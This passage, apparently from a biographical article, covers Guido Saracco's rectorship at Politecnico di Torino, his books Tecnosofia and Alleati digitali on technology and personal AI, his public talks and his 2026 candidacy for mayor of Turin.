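The university had started working to bring those scholars in well before then. Its working group on the human and social sciences, called SUSST, spent two years studying how other countries taught these subjects to engineers. It built contacts with EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, and the École Centrale in Paris. Saracco announced the results when he opened the 2020/21 year, in a ceremony that people could only watch online. The press release, Politecnico di Torino's *Un nuovo paradigma formativo* (2020), is dated 24 February 2020, but this must be a slip for 2021, since the release discusses the effects of the pandemic.

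The first measure was to recruit specialists in subjects such as the ethics of technology and the philosophy of engineering to work alongside the engineers. The second was a course called Grandi sfide globali ("Great global challenges"), planned for the following academic year for some 3,600 engineering students. Each class would have two teachers, an engineer and a scholar from the humanities or social sciences, which Saracco called a first for Italy. The themes were energy, health, digital technology, mobility and climate change.

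Both went ahead. In his 2022/23 speech, Saracco said the course was running for thousands of second-year students. Each chose a challenge and worked on a solution in a mixed group, advised by a technologist and a humanist. The themes now included "technologies and humanity". Engineering students could also study moral philosophy, sociology, economics, law and labour policy as part of their degrees. The new specialists became the core of Theseus, a research centre on technology, society and humanity. The university had already had the Nexa centre on the internet and society since 2006.

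Master's students could take part in Challenge@PoliTo projects, where a group from several disciplines worked with a company tutor on a problem about a new product or process. The company usually set the problem, but sometimes the students did. Students learn to deal with a customer and colleagues in these projects, while in Grandi sfide they have to ask whether a technical solution is good for the people it affects.

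Saracco justified all this with a theory of creativity. He borrowed the psychologist Edward de Bono's distinction between vertical thinking, which proceeds logically from what is known, and lateral thinking, which looks at a problem from an unexpected side and tolerates mistakes. He said engineering degrees trained vertical thinking and neglected lateral thinking, whereas architects and designers practised both. Like de Bono, he assigned the two to the left and right halves of the brain. That is a popular simplification, but the argument for group projects does not depend on it.

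His experience also supported mixing the sciences. His artificial leaf projects had depended on several sciences at once, and in 2023 he said that working across disciplines often leads to discoveries within each of them. This is weaker support for adding philosophers, who would help choose problems and judge consequences, because neither contribution shows up in a device's efficiency.

### The university and the city

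Much of the 2022/23 speech was about Turin. The city had 1.2 million inhabitants in 1974, at the height of Fiat's expansion. When Saracco spoke, it had about 850,000 and was losing 5,000 a year. But its universities and academies brought in nearly 2,000 foreigners a year and almost four times as many Italians from other regions. Saracco concluded that education was one of the best ways for Turin to renew its population, provided more of the students stayed after graduating.

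Students first had to find somewhere to live. Saracco estimated that Turin had 30,000 empty flats, while its student residences for people on low incomes had just over 3,000 beds, a third of what was needed. He compared landlords' distrust of foreign students with the Fiat years, when landlords put up signs saying they would not rent to southern Italians. The universities were planning a joint scheme, Torino Students Housing, that would guarantee the rent and manage the contracts to reassure owners.

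He also presented a building plan of about 500 million euros, which he called the largest since the main campus opened. A year later the university put over 300 million of this into buildings for its main activities and about 160 million into research infrastructure financed by Italy's post-pandemic recovery plan. The projects were at different stages, and construction of several buildings in the speech, including a centre for new teaching methods, was due to start in 2023.

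One project the university developed with the city was a digital twin, a detailed computer model of Turin. The city's mayor, Stefano Lo Russo, said at the October 2023 ceremony that it would help with everything from mapping potholes to the new land-use plan.

Saracco also urged the government to set up a national centre for foresight, which would study possible futures before ministers made long-term decisions, as similar bodies do in Finland and Singapore. In 2023 he said that he and the former minister Enrico Giovannini had tried several times without success.

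### Growth in students, staff and income

The university grew considerably in these years. From about 34,000 students in 2018 it went to over 39,000 in 2023, and the number of doctoral students doubled from 700 to about 1,500. Professors and researchers increased from 980 to over 1,280, which reduced the number of students for each of them from 34.7 to 30.6. (In the previous year's speech Saracco had used slightly different starting points, 35,000 students and 950 academics.)

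The electoral rolls provide a separate check on the staff figures. When the university chose his successor in January 2024, electors could cast a total of 1,153.2 votes, according to Politecnico di Torino's *Elezioni del Rettore* (2024). If the formula was the same as in 2018, 961 people had a full vote, 21% more than the 795 who had elected Saracco. This increase is smaller than the one in his figures, but the full-vote roll excludes the more junior fixed-term researchers. Stefano Corgnati won the election in the second round and took over in March.

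Income from competitive research grants rose from 30 million euros a year to over 40 million, and income from research and training contracts rose from 18 million to over 26 million. Saracco expected total external research income to exceed 100 million in 2023, a record, but that depended on temporary grants from the recovery plan.

Some of the other results he listed are harder to credit to him. A year after their master's degree, 90.7% of the Politecnico's graduates had jobs and they earned 1,632 euros a month, compared with 77.6% and 1,370 euros nationally. The national averages cover every subject, and engineers are in demand everywhere, so most of this gap probably has little to do with his reforms. By his account, the university rose from the top 38% to the top 17% of the QS world ranking. In the script, it goes from 87th place to 252nd, but the first number must be a misprint. He credited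 the staff, and said that the interdepartmental research centres, which flourished during his term, had been his predecessor's project.

### Objections from colleagues and students

Saracco acknowledged that many people inside and outside the university at first questioned whether social impact was part of its job. In 2023 he said the effort had been worth it. The national agency that evaluates universities had named the Politecnico the best public university in Italy for its third mission in 2022, which is evidence that it did this work well but does not fully settle whether a university should put its effort there. He also described an early reorganisation of the budget as uncomfortable and unpopular, though it later produced surpluses to invest.

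At the October 2023 ceremony, Saracco spoke on stage with Simone Canevarolo, who represented the students in the academic senate (Politecnico di Torino, 2023). Canevarolo praised the university's training for teachers but said that many of them, including young ones, still taught in the old way. He said that students increasingly felt abandoned by the people who should motivate them, and that the counselling service had more requests than it could handle. He also thought the support for foreign students was insufficient, a year after Saracco had described the housing scheme.

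Saracco replied that change takes time where teachers are rightly free and independent, and that their careers depend mainly on research. Canevarolo asked whether that was fair at an institution whose main purpose was to educate people. "Honestly, no," Saracco answered. He said the university had begun to give more weight to teaching and public work, but the rest was up to the government and parliament. The dependence of careers on research is probably the main limit on his programme, because a young academic who spends a year on an interdisciplinary course may be at a disadvantage in the next competition for a post.

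Saracco promised his full personal commitment on housing and immediately agreed to activate a student council, which had been on hold because the students had not yet settled its rules. He wrote the script of the ceremony himself, so he was willing to let the minister and the mayor hear the criticism in the exchange.

### Artificial intelligence in the speeches

Saracco said little about AI in his speeches for most of his term. "Digital" was one of the five themes of the Grandi sfide course in 2021, but he spoke about technology in general and what engineers should learn. In his 2022/23 speech, he mentioned AI, alongside mechatronics, as the subject of some laboratories in a former Fiat office building. In the same speech, he mainly hoped that digital technology would simplify public administration and improve public services, and he announced a master's course to teach technology to policymakers.

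In October 2023, almost a year after the release of ChatGPT, Saracco had Barbara Caputo, a computer vision specialist at the university, give a long speech on AI. Caputo argued that AI was unavoidable because sensors and digital services produce far more data than people can analyse. But the dominant kind of AI relied on size. Training GPT-3, an early large language model, took an estimated 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity and caused 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. Caputo preferred frugal AI, small models that run inside a drone, a satellite or a machine and use little power.

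Caputo thought workplace safety was a good use for such models. Factories give workers rules and protective equipment, but people still die when they make a mistake. A machine with sensors could detect when someone was too close to a dangerous part and stop by itself. Caputo also wanted the state to certify AI systems, so that people would know whether a person or a program had written the leaflet in their medicine, and how far they could trust a car's automatic braking.

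Saracco gave no views of his own on AI at the ceremony, although *Tecnosofia*, his book with the philosopher Maurizio Ferraris, came out that year.

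## Books and public work on technology and AI, 2023 to 2026

Laterza published *Tecnosofia* in 2023, while Saracco was still rector. He wrote it with Maurizio Ferraris, who teaches philosophy at the University of Turin and has written for many years about documents and the internet. Ferraris was also president of Scienza Nuova, an institute for advanced studies that links his university with the Politecnico. The book's subtitle, "Technology and humanism for a new science", echoes the institute's name. When the book came out, Saracco had been recruiting humanities scholars to teach engineers for about two years.

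### The argument of Tecnosofia

In the 185-page *Tecnosofia* (2023), Ferraris and Saracco defend technology while accepting that it does harm. They describe it with the Greek word *pharmakon*, which means both poison and remedy. Fertilisers made from ammonia, for example, help to feed roughly half the world's people, but the industrial process that produces ammonia also supplied explosives in the First World War. Ferraris and Saracco judge technology's overall effect to be positive, and think humanity will progress further the better technology and humanism work together.

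The two claims depend on each other. Even if technology has done more good than harm over all of history, we can infer little from that about any particular technology, and nothing about who benefits and who is harmed. Someone has to judge each case, and engineers' training does not prepare them to do this alone. This is also why Saracco had paired engineers with humanists in the Politecnico's course on global challenges.

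The book is organized like a building. According to Laterza's table of contents, it opens with a game of ping-pong between the technologist and the philosopher. The ground floor has a lift in need of repair, probably a play on *ascensore sociale* ("social lift"), the usual Italian phrase for social mobility. Each of the next seven floors deals with one "sphere" and the kind of wealth it contains.

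| Floor | Sphere | Kind of wealth | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Icnosphere (from the Greek for "trace") | Technological capital | Technique, resilience, progress, growth |
| 2 | Infosphere | Semantic capital | Information, intelligence, privacy, documents as media |
| 3 | Docusphere | Syntactic capital | Capitalisation, mobilisation, value, surplus value |
| 4 | Anthroposphere | Human capital | Foundation, life, health, variety |
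| 5 | Biosphere | Ecological capital | Nature, the planet, the environment, sustainability |
| 6 | Noosphere (from the Greek for "mind") | Epistemological capital | Ontology, technology, epistemology, teleology |
| 7 | Axiosphere (from the Greek for "value") | The heritage of humanity | Novelty, renewability, wealth, equity |

The order makes sense given Ferraris's earlier philosophy, in which technology begins with the trace. A notch on a stick or a sharpened stone preserves some past effort, so the next person does not have to start from nothing. Ferraris calls this hysteresis, a term from physics for an effect that outlasts its cause. Information adds meaning to the traces, and documents turn them into something people can accumulate and trade. The fourth and fifth floors add the living beings that technology is supposed to serve and the natural world they depend on. The sixth is about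 knowledge, including the question of what technology is for. The seventh is about value: what is new, what can be renewed, and how fairly people share the result.

The top two floors take their names from Karl Marx's slogan "from each according to his ability, to each according to his needs". The eighth floor covers work and education, and the ninth covers dreams, needs, consumption and values. The roof terrace is called "technodicy". The philosopher Leibniz coined "theodicy" for the defence of God's goodness in a world that contains evil, and a technodicy is a similar defence of technology.

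### Recorded data as capital

The claim with the most practical consequences is that the records people leave online are a form of capital. Suppose someone in Turin uses a phone to look up the morning trains to Milan. The timetable is useful to the traveller because of what it means. The company that runs the service gets a record of a search for Milan, made from a phone in a certain district at seven in the morning. A person would learn almost nothing from that record, but a computer can compare it with millions of others and predict where people will travel, what they will buy and which advertisements they will notice. This is roughly the difference between semantic capital, like the timetable, and syntactic capital, like the record.

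A short calculation shows where the value comes from. If a company estimates the share of travellers who stay at home when it rains, and has records from n people chosen at random, its margin of error is at most about

1/√n

With 100 people this is 10 percentage points, with 10,000 it is 1 point, and with a million it is 0.1. Removing one person's records from the million makes no measurable difference, so a company would have little reason to pay that person. But without any records, the company could not make the estimate at all. The records are valuable as a collection, so a scheme that treats users as a group makes more sense than one that pays each of them separately.

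Such a collection is like a machine that its owner can use repeatedly and enlarge with the earnings, except that anyone with access can copy it. European data protection law already entitles people to a copy of much of the data they have given a company, so a body acting for many users could in principle build a second collection without taking the first away. The book has a section on Webfare, Ferraris's name for using the value of such data to pay for social welfare.

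Ferraris connects this with the future of work. He thinks machines can take over production but not consumption, because they have no needs. People without jobs still produce records when they watch, buy, travel and search, so in his view they still contribute to the economy and have a claim on part of what it earns.

The weak point is the size of that claim. For Marx, surplus value was what workers produced beyond the value of their wages, and a section on the third floor of the book has the same name. An internet company's profits also depend on its engineers, data centres and advertisers, and users already get services that many of them would pay for. It is fairly easy to accept that users help create the capital, but much harder to calculate what anyone owes them. The claim also depends on companies continuing to need new records of human behaviour.

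### What each author brought

Much of this framework is recognisably Ferraris's. He had already written about documents, mobilisation through the internet and Webfare, notably in *Documanità* (2021). Doppiozero's reviewer credits him with starting that book from human beings and their traits, and with avoiding two mistakes: treating every problem as one for technology to solve, and dreaming of escaping technology altogether. *Tecnosofia* also avoids both mistakes.

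Saracco's clearest contribution is on the eighth floor, where five pages on "communities of knowledge and innovation" directly precede four on Webfare. The communities, which he had proposed to the university minister in 2020, are sites shared by universities and companies. His experience also fits the sections on education and sustainability. Of the two practical proposals, the communities are meant to help people and firms produce more, and Webfare is meant to spread the proceeds.

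### Prometeo and Biennale Tecnologia

Saracco's successor as rector, Stefano Corgnati, kept him at the centre of the university's public work. On 4 November 2024 the Politecnico launched Prometeo – Tech Cultures, a platform for plays, short films, books, podcasts, videos and exhibitions. Saracco was curator of both Prometeo and the festival Biennale Tecnologia. Politecnico di Torino's *At Politecnico technology and society become increasingly intertwined* (2024) explains that Prometeo was to continue the festival's work between editions. Prometeo began with lessons for secondary schools across Italy, from November 2024 to April 2025, on subjects including energy, health technology and AI. Politecnico di Torino also lists concerts on music and technology, dinner talks and a day of discussions about scarce raw materials.

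In the Italian press release (Politecnico di Torino, 2024), Saracco says he wants to give citizens confidence that science and technology will be decisive for humanity's great challenges, "se indirizzate eticamente" ("if directed ethically"). Stefano Sacchi, the vice-rector for relations with society, was more guarded. He said that technology can worsen as well as reduce the inequalities that threaten democracy, and wanted the university to study how governments manage it. The two positions are compatible, but a festival meant to build confidence in technology has to take some care to include its critics.

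For the 2026 Biennale, the university invited people in Italy and abroad to apply as guest curators. Each chosen project had to include at least 15 events, and the curators would work with Corgnati, Sacchi and Saracco.

While he was curator, Saracco also moderated a round table on AI and employment, part of Politecnico di Torino's programme *Sostituiti o potenziati?* ("Replaced or enhanced?"). In the same programme, Elena Previtera of the technology company Reply lectured on the skills firms need as they adopt AI, and Daniele Quercia, who directs Nokia Bell Labs in Cambridge, spoke on whether AI will work for people or replace them.

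Saracco also continued to work in chemistry. The second edition of his popular book *Chimica verde 5.0* came out in 2025, and in 2026 he was still a full professor at the Politecnico, teaching the chemical foundations of technology.

### Alleati digitali

His main work on AI is *Alleati digitali. La nostra IA personale* ("Digital allies. Our personal AI"), which he wrote alone and Laterza published in 2026. It covers personal AI, an assistant that serves one individual, and how people might study, work and live with one in about ten years. *Tecnosofia* treated technology in general, while in this book Saracco describes a single product and asks how society should design it. *Consigli di lettura*, a magazine's page of reading recommendations from April 2026, summarises his view of AI as "non una minaccia" ("not a threat") but a tool to design.

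Fondazione Pirelli's *AI and humans, the alliance and its conditions* quotes Saracco's definition of the digital ally in English. He describes it as a device that will run on generative AI. It will enter people's lives during advanced education, once their brains have developed sufficiently in adolescence, and stay with them until they die, while its hardware and software improve. His one constraint is that the human must always keep control, evaluation and the final decision.

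He gives a good deal of space to the reasons for waiting until after adolescence. Laterza's table of contents lists a chapter comparing human learning with machine learning, including a section on the "four pillars of learning", the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene's phrase for attention, active engagement, feedback on errors and consolidation. An assistant that answers every question at once could weaken at least two of these, because the student no longer has to try first and find out where the attempt went wrong. The risk is smaller for someone who has already learned to work through problems. A later chapter covers what AI can do for education and creativity and ends with a section on the "revenge of the humanities".

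Part of this timetable is already out of date. By December 2026 general-purpose AI assistants were helping huge numbers of people to study and work, including many teenagers doing homework. Schools and parents now have to decide how to limit or guide a tool that pupils already have. The lifelong device has yet to arrive. Saracco considers both a smartphone and a wearable, and includes a section on early failures. The best-known failure of this kind was the AI Pin, a small voice assistant worn on clothes. Its maker, Humane, stopped selling it in February 2025, less than a year after its release.

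The constraint on final decisions is hard to guarantee. A doctor who checks an assistant's diagnoses against the patient and sometimes rejects them has kept control, but one who approves two hundred a day without looking makes the final decision only formally. As the assistant improves, there are fewer mistakes to catch and it becomes more tempting to stop checking. Saracco's list includes "evaluation", which helps because it requires people to understand the advice as well as accept it, but they need time and knowledge to do that.

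### Brain data, law and the role of the state

Saracco covers legal and neurological dangers at greatest length. His 28-page chapter on "the rules of the game" begins with "brains under attack". It discusses Neuralink, Elon Musk's company that implants electrodes in the brain, and other devices that connect brains to machines. He distinguishes between reading the brain, which means recording its signals, and writing to it, which means stimulating it to change its activity. Reading can allow a paralysed person to move a cursor on a screen, and doctors already use stimulation to relieve the tremor of Parkinson's disease. A device that only reads threatens a person's privacy, while one that writes could also affect what the person feels or wants.

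This leads Saracco to discuss "neuro-rights", which are proposed legal protections for brain data and against interference with the mind, and whether existing fundamental rights already provide them. He also devotes about three pages to the European Union's AI Act, which sets stricter requirements for AI systems whose use can do more harm to people. A lifelong assistant is hard to classify under the Act because it has so many uses. Chatting about a film carries few obligations, but the law counts systems that grade students or select job applicants as high-risk. Saracco ends the chapter by considering what should happen to the ally when its owner is gone.

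Ownership of the data matters even more for a personal AI than for the platforms in *Tecnosofia*. An assistant that accompanies someone from university to old age would hold a record of their questions, mistakes, illnesses and work that no search engine could match. If a company kept that record, it would have the syntactic capital of a whole life, and the user's right to make the final decision would not change that. Saracco wants the alliance between people and AI to go ahead "con buona pace delle Big Tech" (whether the large technology companies like it or not), and he wants the state to steer the AI's development. But the section on the state's role is only about a page long, compared with eight or nine pages on smartphones and wearables.

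None of the book's headings mentions catastrophic risk from AI or the possibility that advanced systems might pursue their own aims. Saracco may touch on these under a broader heading, such as the four pages on risks and opportunities for individuals and communities. These topics matter to his constraint, which assumes that the assistant will leave the decision to the human whenever the human wants it. AI safety researchers treat ensuring this as a separate technical problem.

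On employment, Saracco discusses companies and the professions separately, then considers the ally as a way to provide welfare. Webfare would use the income from data to support people, whereas an ally would support them directly with a service.

### Talks in 2026

Saracco turned the book into a monologue for the stage. He was due to perform it on 24 March 2026 at OGR Torino, a cultural centre in the city's former railway workshops, to open that year's series of talks on AI. OGR Torino's *Mind Machines* describes AI as an ally for "study, work and everyday decisions". A performance in Padua followed on 20 May, with musical interludes by a choir. The organisers called the evening "alleata o rivale?" ("ally or rival?"), according to Università di Padova's *Intelligenza artificiale*.

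Saracco was both the curator of the 2026 Biennale, which fell between these dates, and a scheduled speaker. On 17 April he was to speak about AI in a show built around *Prometheus Bound*, the Greek tragedy about the titan whom Zeus chained to a rock for giving fire to humanity. According to agor.app's *Prometeo Talks*, five speakers would take the part of the chorus leader, and actors would sing, dance and comment between their talks, as a Greek chorus did. The other four subjects were food, work, the environment and sport. Fire is perhaps the oldest example of a *pharmakon*, so the story suited Saracco's view of technology.

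agor.app's *Connessi Ma Disconnessi* ("Connected but disconnected") lists Saracco on a panel two days later with the comedian Maccio Capatonda and the journalist Francesco Marino. They were to discuss why people feel isolated despite having more connections than ever, and how AI removes the friction and surprises of real life. A personal AI could easily make this isolation worse, because an assistant that is always available and rarely disagrees removes more of that friction than a social network does.

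### Candidacy for mayor of Turin

On 11 November 2026 Saracco announced that he would run for mayor in the 2027 election, with a civic project called Torino Innova ("Turin innovates"). Farina (2026), in *Guido Saracco si candida a sindaco di Torino*, reports that his campaign centres on work, young people and the city's neighbourhoods. Saracco named three great changes that will affect Turin: global warming, artificial intelligence, and a population that is ageing and having fewer children. Scerba (2026), in *«Torino è di tutte e di tutti»*, reports that he left Biennale Tecnologia and Prometeo to run, and also lists the future of work among his themes.

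Scerba also mentions the "Castellani model". Valentino Castellani was a professor at the Politecnico who entered politics from outside the parties and was mayor from 1993 to 2001. Two days before the announcement, Pasteris (2026) reported in *Guido Saracco si prepara a candidarsi a sindaco di Torino* that Saracco was likewise starting without party agreements and hoped to attract dissatisfied voters from both the centre-left and the centre-right. The sitting centre-left mayor, Stefano Lo Russo, is a geology professor at the Politecnico.

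According to Farina (2026), in *Torino 2027, Italia Viva sostiene Lo Russo*, the small centrist party Italia Viva was backing Lo Russo by 16 November, while Carlo Calenda, leader of the centrist party Azione, was leaning towards Saracco. Chiara Appendino, a former mayor from the Five Star Movement, said her party would put forward its own alternative.
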